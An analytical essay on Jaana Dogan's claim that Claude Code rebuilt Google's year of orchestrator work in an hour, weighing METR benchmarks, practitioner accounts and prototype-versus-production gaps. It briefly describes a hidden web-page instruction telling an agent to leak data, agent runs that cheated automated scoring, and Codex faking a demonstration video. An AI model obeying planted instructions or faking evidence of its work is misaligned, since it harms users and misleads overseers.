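# Did Claude Code match a Google team's year of work in one hour? The debate over Jaana Dogan's claim

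## What Jaana Dogan claimed and what Claude Code built

Jaana Dogan is a principal engineer at Google who works on the Gemini API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Gemini, Google's family of language models. At the start of January 2026, she posted on X that Claude Code, a programming tool from Google's competitor Anthropic, had generated in an hour what she and her colleagues had built the year before. About a day later, she explained that Claude Code had produced a toy version, and that Google had spent the year building several versions of the system and comparing them. Programmers disagreed sharply about how much of the year's work Claude Code had replaced.

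The post spread fast, partly because of who wrote it. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing trade, reported 5.4 million views within hours (other counts differ because reporters checked X's rising counter at different times), and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the post onto his weblog. Dogan has worked at Google for more than twelve years over several stints, and also at Amazon Web Services and GitHub. Programmers know her by her online name, rakyll, and even *The Influentists* (2026), a blog post attacking her claim as hype, begins with warm words about her. She was also praising a rival's product, though Google has its own coding tools. One commentator quoted in *Claude Codes*, a collection of reactions to the tool, was shocked that Google let its engineers use Claude Code at all, but not that it did the work in an hour.

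### Coding agents and harnesses

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. A coding agent puts the model in a loop with ordinary software that carries out its requests, with little human input between steps. A person starts the loop by typing an instruction, called a prompt. The model might respond with a request to open a file, and the software opens it and adds its contents to the model's next input. When the model writes code, the software runs it. If the program crashes, the software sends the error message back to the model, which edits the code and tries again. The agent can repeat this cycle many times in an hour.

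Programmers use the word "harness" for the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working loop. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and users can choose which Claude model runs inside it. Willison regards Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, as general agent harnesses that only look like programming tools. The distinction between model and harness matters for deciding what impressed Dogan, because a good result can come from a better model, a better harness or both.

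Dogan did not say which model she used, but it was most likely Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, published his working habits at around the same time and named Opus 4.5 as his default. PPC Land links the tool to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had already superseded. Cherny's main advice was to give the model a way to check its work, which he estimates doubles or triples the quality of the result. He also starts most sessions by revising a plan with the model until it is sound. Dogan did not mention doing either. Her posts are consistent both with correcting a plan over several rounds and with pasting in a prompt and leaving the model to work alone. The first would involve much more expert guidance.

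### What a distributed agent orchestrator does

Dogan asked Claude Code for a distributed agent orchestrator, a system that assigns work to many AI agents on different machines, tracks their state and recovers when one fails. Wide demand for such systems is recent. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani (2026) told an audience of programmers in March 2026 that most developers had worked with one assistant in one conversation six months earlier but now managed teams of agents.

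For example, a retailer that wants to compare its prices with those of sixty competitors might split the job among three agents, each on its own machine. Agent A reads the retailer's prices from a database, Agent B collects the competitors' prices from their websites, and Agent C writes a report comparing the two.

The orchestrator starts A and B at once and holds C back, because C has nothing to work on yet. A finishes within a minute. The orchestrator stores A's table to pass to C later, and A's machine is free for another job. B is slower. After each website, B sends in what it found and the orchestrator adds a line to a log on disk. After site 40, the machine running B loses power. When the orchestrator has received no messages from B for a set time, it treats B as lost. It starts a fresh agent on a fourth machine with a copy of the log, and that agent continues from site 41. Once all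 sixty sites are done, C gets both tables and writes the report.

Other cases are harder. Suppose B was placing orders instead of reading prices, and the power failed after an order went through but before the orchestrator logged it. The replacement agent would find no trace of the order and place it again. Two agents might also change the same record in the same second, and one change would overwrite the other. The machine that runs the orchestrator can fail too, and then the whole job is lost unless the log survives elsewhere. The person who asked for the report may also close their laptop halfway through and expect everything to be in order when they reopen it.

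Google's *Agent Executor (AX)*, an open-source program released in May 2026, is a public example of how to handle these cases. One controller coordinates every call that users and agents make. Only that controller writes to the shared state, which keeps two changes from colliding. It also records each event in a numbered log. A user who loses the connection after event 12 sends in that number and receives the later events. After a crash, the user can resume the unfinished run from the log. The log can also be copied up to an earlier event so that the agents can try a different path from there.

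Each of these choices has a drawback. A single controller keeps the records consistent, but all the traffic has to pass through it. Logging every small step leaves less work to redo after a crash but slows the system down the rest of the time. Teams that want different things from an orchestrator can disagree about these choices for months without anyone being wrong, which helps explain how Google could build several versions without settling on one.

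### The posts of 2 to 4 January

Dogan's first post went up at 23:57 UTC on 2 January 2026. The post's ID on X, which encodes the posting time, confirms this to the minute. Reports disagree about the date because of time zones. PPC Land gives 12:57 AM on 3 January, which is the same moment in Central European time, while the copy embedded in *The Influentists* is dated 2 January.

Dogan began with "I'm not joking and this isn't funny." She wrote that Google had been trying to build distributed agent orchestrators "since last year", that there were various options, and that "not everyone is aligned". She said she had given Claude Code a description of the problem and "it generated what we built last year in an hour", the claim that made the headlines. In a follow-up, she wrote that the result was not perfect and that she was still iterating on it. She advised sceptics to try a coding agent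 on something complex in a field they know well, where they can judge the output.

Dogan's wording was less specific than the headlines. In January 2026 "last year" means 2025, so PPC Land is wrong to place the work "throughout 2024". *'This Isn't Funny'* (Rahul M, 2026) also goes further than she did by saying the team had grappled with the task for over a year. Her first post does not establish that the work filled 2025, since it would also fit a project that began that autumn. The best evidence for a full year is her reply of 4 January, which described the last 12 months as a time of "validating different options". Her "we" does not show how many people were involved. As she phrased it, the hour is the time Claude Code took to generate the system. She did not say how long she spent writing the description beforehand or improving the result afterwards.

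In replies on 3 January to questions about the prompt, Dogan said it was a three-paragraph description with "no real details" because she could not share anything proprietary. She wanted to see how good Claude Code was, so she had it make a toy version that drew on some "existing ideas". A toy version here means a prototype that shows an idea working but is not fit for real users. A production system is software that real users depend on, with the testing, security, monitoring and maintenance this requires.

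So the most important qualification was public within about a day of the first post. The Decoder's original article of 3 January already mentioned the three paragraphs and the simplified build. *The Influentists* accuses Dogan of hype first and context later. The first post did badly need the context, but the complaint omits these replies and treats the longer thread of 4 January as the moment she admitted what she had left out.

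In the press, Rahul M also changed Dogan's phrase "existing ideas" to "publicly available ideas". Her wording doesn't make clear whether she meant ideas from public projects, ideas her colleagues had developed at Google, or both.

In another reply, about two hours after the first post, Dogan wrote that the industry "has never been a zero-sum game" and that it was easy to give a competitor credit where it was due. She called Claude Code impressive work and said it made her more motivated. When asked about Google's competitive position, she answered "Beating is the goal" and added that Anthropic had done a great job on its harness. Another user asked when Gemini would reach the same level, and she replied that Google was working hard on it: "The models and the harness."

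Her astonishment was about several years of progress as well as this one hour. She compared the result with her own past predictions about AI coding tools, at least two of which had been too low. By her account, the tools could complete single lines of code in 2022 and whole sections in 2023. By 2024 they could work across several files and build simple apps, and in 2025 they could create and restructure entire codebases. In 2022 she had not believed that the 2024 level could work as a product for developers worldwide, and in 2023 she had thought the level of early 2026 was five years away.

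On 4 January, by PPC Land's dating, Dogan wrote that the industry had so much complexity and red tape that "it's a miracle that the whole thing isn't grinding to a halt". She said companies could not keep asking people to perform at full strength while fighting through conflict, and would either remove the contention or "end up removing people". She called the controversy over coding agents a symptom of the real issue, which was the state of the industry and the job market.

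A little over an hour later, and almost 28 hours after her first post, Dogan posted a thread meant to "cut through the noise". She explained that Google had built several versions of the system during the year, each with tradeoffs, and that there was no clear winner. She said a coding agent given the best ideas that survived this process can produce a decent toy version in about an hour. What she had built that weekend "isn't production grade and is a toy version, but a useful starting point".

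In the rest of the thread, Dogan wrote that it takes years to learn ideas, ground them in products and arrive at patterns that last. For someone who has that insight, she said, it is "totally trivial today to take your knowledge and build it again". She added that this had not been possible in the past, and that a system built from scratch comes without the baggage of the old one. She granted that organizational inertia can be real, but said it is also hard to build infrastructure that suits many different uses at a large company.

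With this she split the year into coding time, spent writing and debugging code once people have decided what to build, and design and exploration time, spent trying options, comparing them and agreeing on what to build. The first post reads as a comparison between Claude Code's hour and the whole year. With the thread as context, the hour seems more like a replacement for a last round of coding, after most of the exploration was over.

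Dogan wrote in the same thread that the quality surprised her because Claude Code had given her good recommendations even though she had not prompted in depth about design choices. In another reply that day, she wrote that it "picked up the right design choices from a very minimal description". She said she had known the ideal architectural pattern by the end of the year, and that the tool had come up with it without instructions. These statements are in tension with her remark about prompting with the best surviving ideas. PPC Land reports as fact that the generated architecture matched the patterns that survived Google's evaluation, but the only evidence for the match is Dogan's judgment.

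### What Dogan did not publish

Claude Code built a prototype of a distributed agent orchestrator, but very little else about it is public. Dogan released neither the code nor her three-paragraph prompt. Nobody outside Google can inspect the 2025 versions because they are secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the prompt, which she said contained nothing proprietary.

Dogan also did not give the size of the Google team or say how much of its time went into the orchestrator rather than other duties. Nor did she describe how she compared the two systems. Presumably she read the code, ran it and relied on her experience, as she advised sceptics to do, but she listed no features and reported no tests. She did not say whether the prototype survives the loss of an agent halfway through a job, like agent B in the retailer's case, which is the first thing someone checking the claim would ask. If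 Google had several versions and no winner, "what we built last year" does not refer to a single system, and Claude Code's result could be close to one version and far from the others. *The Influentists* complains that people who make such claims rarely share code, data or method, which is accurate in this case.

### Google since January

In early January, Dogan told a questioner that Google allowed Claude Code only for open-source projects, not internal work, so the commentator who was shocked at Google's permissiveness had overestimated it. The restriction also fits her test, which used a toy problem and no company material. An April Bloomberg report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*, similarly said that Google barred most employees from using competing tools such as Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns. A former employee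 said people could request an exception if they had a business case. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Google engineers still preferred Claude Code.

By September, Google had widened its engineers' access to a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, for internal coding, according to *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026). Engineers use the model through Antigravity, Google's own development platform, under quotas. A Google spokesperson confirmed that they may use selected outside models alongside Gemini for specialized work.

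Google has also released a system of the kind Dogan described. She and Bao, an engineering director at Google, announced it on 20 May 2026 in *Introducing Agent Executor, Google's distributed Agent Runtime* (Dogan and Bao, 2026). The system is AX, the program with the single controller and the numbered log. A runtime is software that other programs run on, and this one starts agents on different machines, keeps their state and resumes them after a failure. Dogan and Bao added that AX runs agents in isolated environments, so that harmful code in one cannot damage the rest. According to Techzine's *Google launches open source runtime for AI agents*, Google reasons that agents are turning from simple assistants into systems that stay active for long periods and run across many services.

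Dogan and Bao wrote that they built AX on lessons from solving these problems inside Google, but their announcement did not mention the January prototype. In the documentation, Google credits earlier work on distributed harnesses at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, as a heavy influence. That is consistent with Dogan's account of a company that had tried several designs, but it does not identify any of them as the system she had in mind in January. Neither source shows that AX is the finished form of the prototype or the winning design that Google lacked in 2025.

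AX was also far from settled when Google released it as a preview. Google warned that changes to the protocols for resuming interrupted work would break existing programs. In the version of 13 August, Google's *Agent Executor (AX)* (2026) was still in "active early development", with major breaking changes to come before a stable release. Google had also stopped accepting outside code contributions while it worked on the core architecture.

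## Whether one expert's report shows an advance in coding agents

Dogan's posts are one person's account of one weekend, and nobody outside Google can repeat her comparison. Such evidence is usually too weak to establish anything about a technology, but her report deserves more attention than most because she already knew the problem. Code for an orchestrator can impress a visitor in a demonstration and still place an order twice after a power failure. Someone whose team had worked on the problem for a year would know which parts tend to go wrong and could compare the new design with several old ones.

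Dogan's surprise is also some evidence of an advance because, by her own account, she had underestimated the tools at least twice. Praise from an engineer who raves about every new tool would tell us little. The Decoder quotes her as saying that the gains were "beyond what anyone could have imagined". That is an overstatement, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly imagined larger ones. She was also recalling her earlier expectations, and people who have just been surprised may remember their expectations as lower than they were.

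Dogan also advised sceptics to try an agent in their own field, where they can judge the results themselves. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic of coding agents, ran a long test of this kind. According to Willison, who collects such accounts, Woolf began with simple programs for gathering YouTube data and worked up to porting scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, to another language. Willison groups Woolf's account with other posts by people who decided that coding agents "got good in November". Woolf's experience makes it less likely that Dogan was just unusually easy to impress, though it can't confirm what happened at Google.

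### The marks of hype in *The Influentists*

The most developed attack on her report is the essay *The Influentists*, which describes a pattern of respected technical people using large audiences to spread claims that are unproven at best and misleading at worst. Dogan is one of several examples. Another is Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer who announced a goal of using AI to rewrite the company's huge C and C++ codebases in the Rust language by 2030. When programmers objected, he explained that it was a research project.

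The essayist later wrote on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, that the piece targeted nobody in particular (the comment is copied on frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum). But much of the essay is about Dogan's posts, so it is fair to check whether she fits its description of an "influentist". The essayist says an influentist has four marks but lists only three.

The first is presenting a personal anecdote as a universal truth. Dogan's opening post mostly doesn't do this. It reports one event, and the essayist's only evidence against it is its tone ("I'm not joking and this isn't funny"). She also told sceptics to run their own test, which is close to the opposite of the "trust-me-bro" culture the essayist complains about. Her most sweeping statement came in the thread meant to calm things down, where she wrote that it is now "totally trivial" for people to take their knowledge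 and build it again, a claim that one toy version does little to support.

The second mark, the absence of reproducible proof, does apply to her.

The third is strategic ambiguity, which means making a claim vague enough that its author can retreat to a "clarification" when challenged. The first post was ambiguous. Readers could not tell how long the "description of the problem" was or how much "what we built" covered, and many assumed the most dramatic meaning. But the ambiguity may not have been strategic. Dogan supplied the context within 28 hours, before most of the press coverage and before the essay, and someone trying to profit from a misunderstanding would have had reason to wait longer.

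The third mark is also a poor test, because a careless but honest author and a schemer would both post something too strong, meet objections and add context. If clarifying counts against the author, and failing to clarify presumably counts against her even more, nothing she did after the first post could clear her. A better test is whether the later posts contradict the first, and in part they do. Dogan later described "what we built last year" as a toy version, and "a description of the problem" as a prompt informed by the best ideas that had survived. The first post therefore overstated the achievement, whatever Dogan intended.

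A quick correction can still fail to reach people. Even the essayist passed over Dogan's first replies, and readers who saw only a screenshot were less likely to find them. The essay makes a good point about junior programmers, who see that someone has built a year of work in an hour, can't do it themselves and conclude that they are failing. That is a reason to write more carefully, but it has no bearing on whether Claude Code did what Dogan described.

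Even if everything Dogan wrote was true, selective reporting is a better reason for doubt than any the essay gives. Suppose a coding agent succeeds at a very hard job one time in twenty. If five thousand engineers try it over a holiday, about 250 will succeed, and those are the people who post. A single success shows that the agent can do the job, but not how often it does. Dogan didn't say how many times she had tried to build the orchestrator with Claude Code.

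Her report also doesn't compare the result with an older agent's. A test for an advance would give Claude Code the same three paragraphs with a model from early 2025, but Dogan didn't describe running one. Her sense of progress came from her general experience with these tools, which is some evidence of an advance.

### The demand for the prompt

Many commenters on Hacker News wanted to repeat the test themselves. In the thread about The Decoder's article, a user called 63stack complained that neither the code nor the prompt was available, asked why nobody had shared a three-paragraph text, and blamed reporters for never asking to see it. Another user, strange_quark, described a familiar routine in which people ask for the prompt, then for the finished program, and are refused both times. A third commenter accepted that a demand for evidence was a valid argument, though he or she had been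 scolding people who dismissed Google's engineers as incompetent.

The demand to publish the prompt and code is reasonable because publishing them would have taken little effort and let others test the result. Other people could have run the prompt twenty times and counted the sound results, then tried it on older models and Google's own. With the code, any specialist could have shut down a machine halfway through a job to see what happened.

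Confidentiality is a good reason for Dogan to withhold Google's own versions, so readers would have to take her word that the two systems matched even if she released everything else. It is a weak reason to withhold the prompt, which she had already typed into a competitor's product. Google may require approval before an engineer publishes anything about a project like this, or she may not have wanted millions of people scrutinizing a prompt of three hastily written paragraphs, but she gave neither reason.

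Dogan didn't share her prompt, which leaves her report unverified but doesn't make it false. An engineer testing a tool alone at the weekend has no duty to publish everything needed to replicate the test, but readers can reasonably trust her report less than a published experiment.

### Testimony against interest

A commenter in the same thread gave Dogan's claim extra weight because she was "speaking against the interests" of her own company. Courts treat some statements that damage the speaker the same way, on the theory that people seldom invent them. Dogan had told millions of potential Gemini customers that a rival's tool astonished her. Another commenter thought it embarrassing for Google that an employee considered this acceptable to post.

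One reply asked whether Google had sold its stake in Anthropic, since a company that owns part of a competitor still benefits when it loses customers to that competitor. In the discussion of the essay, a commenter put the stake at 14% in early 2026, without giving a source. Even if that figure is right, Google loses more than it gains when a customer moves a dollar of spending from Gemini to Claude, because it loses the whole dollar and owns only 14% of the company that receives it. The stake therefore doesn't make the post an advertisement for Google's investments. Promoting them would also be a strange motive for an engineer who works every day on the product losing the customer.

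Dogan's post supports two conclusions, and the argument from interest strengthens only one of them, that Claude Code was better than Google's equivalent. Her willingness to say this makes it more credible because it goes against Google's interest. The other conclusion, which is the one at issue here, is that coding agents in general had become very powerful. Google also sells coding agents and has spent enormous sums on AI, and one commenter compared the story to a butcher recommending meat. Her employer's interest and her enthusiasm therefore both favor this conclusion.

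Dogan's position at Google is not strong evidence either way. She seems to have been a sincere and well-informed witness, but to a single event. Measurements that don't involve her are better evidence of whether coding agents had improved, and by how much.

### METR's time horizons

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its best-known measure is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

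METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at the number. It first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores most of the results. Staff check for runs in which the agent got the score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

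$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is one half.

METR originally put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the model Dogan most likely used, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, the highest it had published at the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, rounds this to 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Fitting the curve to these two points gives a *b* of about 0.58 and implies that Opus 4.5 would complete roughly 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks.

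Dogan's hour is the time Claude Code spent working, while METR's hours are the time a person would need. METR gives no exact ratio between the two but says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. At that rate, an hour of Claude Code's work replaces something like a day of one person's programming, which is impressive but far less than a team's year.

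METR's measurements therefore make the modest version of Dogan's story quite believable. If a capable contractor would need a day or two to write a toy orchestrator from a clear description, Opus 4.5 would have had a one-in-three to one-in-two chance of producing one without help, and Dogan was there to help. Nothing in METR's results suggests that a model of that generation could do a year's worth of work in one go.

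"Half the time" is also an average, so a model can reliably complete one task and consistently fail another that would take a person just as long. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of tasks of roughly that length and never completed another third. Its results varied on the rest. Building an orchestrator may have been the kind of task Opus 4.5 was good at.

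The horizon varies even more outside programming. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within programming, a task's length doesn't always predict its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs whose prices should reflect the hours involved, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success at it, and the METR researcher still didn't know why.

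The exact figure for Opus 4.5 is also uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. In late January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other times were estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis published in the autumn, examined how errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which for Opus 4.5 means anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours. The rate of progress was much less sensitive, and the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, the analysis did not test for one possible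 bias, which is that the human testers may have been stronger on the harder tasks.

The other analysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), concerns what an increase in the horizon means. Fithian re-estimated the figures for 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required a much larger one. The models that led up to Opus 4.5 had to make the second increase, which makes the advance by the end of 2025 look more substantial.

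Progress since then has been fast. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026. The first reported figure was 14.5 hours, before METR corrected a statistical mistake. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it still sometimes misread nuanced instructions.

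METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents results from a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours, that is about eight times the figure for Opus 4.5 in less than a year, though the multiple is rough because the task sets differ. In a small METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6.

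Some of the successes on long tasks were not genuine. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed. A bigger limitation is that METR's older tasks are well specified and have answers that can be checked, while most jobs are messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people graded the work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

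Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new tasks included designing new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

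Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models inside OpenAI and Google handle far shorter tasks in practice than estimates on METR's scale suggest. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He derived the estimates from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's own tests, so the comparison is stronger evidence against extrapolating the chart than against the chart itself. But it is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of an employee's ordinary work.

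This complicates Dogan's strongest claim, that Claude Code chose a good architecture from a minimal description, because that choice takes judgment. METR's original tasks don't test judgment much, and results on its newer ones suggest that models still had trouble with related kinds of judgment ten months later. Dogan may still have been right about the orchestrator. Picking a sensible design for a familiar kind of software is easier than inventing a useful evaluation, since programmers have published many such designs and a model can learn from them.

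### Willison's turning point in November 2025

Programmers who used the tools every day noticed a change just before Dogan did. On 4 January 2026, the day he copied her posts onto his weblog, Willison (2026) wrote that the models released in November, which he named as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, felt like an inflection point. He said they were only incrementally better than their predecessors but had crossed "an invisible capability line", and many harder coding problems had suddenly opened up. In later accounts he replaces GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, the model OpenAI released in November.

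In April, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026), Willison recalled that code from earlier agents mostly worked but needed very close attention, whereas the new agents did what he asked almost all of the time. By then he was typing only about 5% of his code himself. He could no longer judge how long software would take, because a job he would once have put at two weeks might now take twenty minutes. *November Inflection* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes how its author similarly stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades.

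These accounts are not fully independent. The article quotes Willison, Willison quoted Dogan, and all of them were reacting to the same few products. Timing also made the change look more sudden. Willison (2026) points out in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that the new models arrived just before the December holidays, when he and many other programmers had time to experiment. A real improvement followed by two free weeks would likely produce a burst of amazed posts around New Year. Still, Willison was describing months of daily work across many projects, so the worry about one lucky attempt hardly applies to his account.

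METR's results only partly match Willison's account. Opus 4.5 set a record at the 50% level, but Willison was talking about reliability, which the 80% horizon measures more closely. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of earlier models and slightly below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was also released in November. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.5 was better at long jobs but not noticeably more reliable on short ones.

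One explanation is that the improvement was partly in something METR wasn't measuring. Its tasks come with clear instructions, while people at work tend to give vague ones. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it said that testers found the model could handle ambiguity and weigh tradeoffs "without hand-holding". Anthropic was promoting its own product, but Willison concluded a year later that the claim had held up. Dogan was surprised by the same ability, since she had said little about design and still got good recommendations. These three accounts, one of them from the seller, aren't a measurement, but they suggest that her experience was fairly typical of people who tried the new model that winter.

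Willison has become more confident since. In January he predicted that within the year it would become undeniable that language models write good code. In September, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026), he judged that this had happened and called his predictions for the year "pretty unambitious". By late November he counted two more turning points. The first came in June and July with Claude Fable 5 and similar models, which can work through a problem by brute force given a clear goal and the right tools. The second came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and making games.

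In a talk in September, he reassured programmers that designing a game people enjoy was still a job for humans. He had to revise that view a few weeks later, when he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his dull strategy game a lot more fun. The model playtested and rebalanced the game for 12 hours, and he found the result deeply entertaining. He hasn't decided whether Fable 5.2, the newest model he discusses, marks a fourth turning point. If it does, he thinks the reason will be that it can build any software a person can imagine and clearly describe.

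## How far a prototype is from a production system

Many programmers thought Dogan had compared two different kinds of thing: a toy version produced by Claude Code and Google's attempt to build infrastructure that many teams could depend on. Her post reminded one Hacker News commenter, who said they loved Claude Code, of the old boast that an intern built at a hackathon what a team spent a year on. The commenter argued that investigating, testing and integrating are harder than writing the code. They cited a rule of thumb that a project takes a month for every day that went into the prototype, and thought it certainly applied at Google.

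Another commenter asked how long it would take to copy the commands of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. The commands are trivial, but customers pay Amazon to keep the service running when machines fail. This commenter would be impressed if a language model could handle every emergency at a service as big as Google Photos without paging a human.

In frontpage's copy of the thread, a user called oncallthrow raised the same point despite finding Opus 4.5 "insanely impressive and frankly scary". The user thought it was great at the first 80% of a project but struggled to finish the last 20% with it, and suspected that influencers and beginners praise the tools so highly because they never get past the 80%. Dogan is neither, but she had spent a weekend on a toy version, so on this project she had only seen the part that agents do well.

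### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration usually shows one job running on a few machines while its builder watches. Many of the differences between a prototype and a production system aren't visible under those conditions. According to PPC Land, Dogan's prototype still needed quality assurance, security, monitoring and integration work. An orchestrator also has to recover from failures while busy and survive its own upgrades.

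A prototype could recover from every crash in a test with three agents and still fail with thousands. In the retailer's case, one machine lost power and the orchestrator replaced one agent. Suppose instead that the orchestrator runs 5,000 agents for many teams, and a network fault cuts off 1,000 of them for a minute. The orchestrator receives no messages from them, treats them all as lost and starts 1,000 replacements at once. Each replacement requests a copy of its log. These requests slow the orchestrator so much that it falls behind on messages from the 4,000 healthy agents and starts replacing those too. When the network comes back, the original 1,000 agents carry on with jobs that their replacements are also doing.

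A demonstration without an attack doesn't show whether a system is secure. Agent B reads web pages written by strangers. A competitor could hide a sentence in a page telling any AI that reads it to send back the retailer's price table, and a language model might follow the instruction. A well-designed orchestrator would give B no access to that table, but one that did give B access would produce the same report in a demonstration with harmless web pages.

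Monitoring seems unnecessary in a demonstration because the builder is watching the program run. In production, a website might change its layout overnight, causing B to record delivery charges as prices. B wouldn't crash, and the retailer would get a normal-looking report full of wrong numbers. To catch this, someone has to decide beforehand what to measure, such as how many prices have halved since yesterday, and whom to alert.

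Integration means connecting the orchestrator to the company's login system, its databases and its rules about who may read what. A demonstration can use a few files on a laptop in place of all these. Dogan's prompt contained nothing proprietary, so Claude Code could hardly have connected her prototype to Google's internal systems.

Upgrade problems appear only once a system has a second version. If a job starts on Monday and the company installs a new version on Tuesday, the new version has to read a log that the old one wrote. Google warned that changes to AX would break its early users' programs, which shows that the difficulty is real.

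An agent can also produce a false demonstration. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to prove which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex made a convincing video of a feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had faked the video in an artificial browser environment. Watching an orchestrator finish a job is therefore weak evidence that the orchestrator works, though nothing suggests that Dogan's prototype was fake, and she could read the code.

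### Brooks's factor of nine

The best-known estimate of this gap comes from *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. Brooks started from a puzzle much like Dogan's. Newspapers occasionally reported that two programmers in a garage had outdone a large team, and programmers believed it because they knew how fast they could work alone. Brooks asked why companies hadn't replaced all their teams with pairs in garages, and answered that the pair and the team were making different things.

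The pair makes a program, which its authors can run on their own machine. Brooks estimated that turning it into a product, which anyone can run, test, repair and extend, takes at least three times the effort of writing the program. The extra work includes handling unusual inputs, testing thoroughly and writing documentation. Making a program part of a larger system also triples the effort, because it has to follow exact rules for exchanging data, stay within limits on memory and time, and work in combination with all the other parts. Google presumably wanted an orchestrator that was both a product and part of a system, so the factors multiply:

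$$3 \times 3 \times 1\ \text{hour} = 9\ \text{hours}$$

The Hacker News rule gives a bigger multiplier of about 21, the number of working days in a month, so an hour becomes between two and three working days. Taken literally, both rules imply that Claude Code could have finished in less than a week what Google had spent a year on, though nobody who cites the rules believes that. Such a result would be even more impressive than the headlines made Dogan's claim sound.

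Both rules are about human effort, so it is a mistake to start from an hour of machine time. If a programmer would need two days to write the same toy version, Brooks's factors give 18 days and the Hacker News rule gives two months. For the Hacker News rule to give a full year, the prototype would have to take a person about 12 days.

These figures are only illustrative. Brooks offered a rule of thumb based on his experience with 1960s software, and he gave each factor as a minimum. More importantly, a fixed ratio holds only if the same people do all the work at their usual speed, and an agent may speed up some parts far more than others. Suppose a project takes 90 days, with 10 for the program and 80 for everything else. If an agent cuts the 10 days to an hour but doesn't help with the rest, the project still takes about 80 days, a saving of 11%. If the agent also halves the rest, the project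 takes about 40 days. The importance of Dogan's one-hour result therefore depends mostly on how much agents speed up the other eight-ninths of the work.

### Whether Google had a finished product

Google may not have had a production system, though the objection assumes it did. Dogan wrote that her colleagues had been "trying to build" orchestrators, and their several versions had produced no clear winner. If those versions were also prototypes, comparing them with Claude Code's prototype is fair, and Brooks's factors don't change the comparison because they apply equally to both sides.

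But "no clear winner" would also describe a company with several working systems, each serving a few teams with its own security and monitoring. Dogan hasn't said which it was. Her remark that it is hard to build infrastructure for many uses at a large company suggests that Google was aiming for a production system, but not that it had built one. AX was still at an early stage in August, which would be a little odd if Google had finished a general-purpose orchestrator in 2025, though it may have had systems it never intended to publish.

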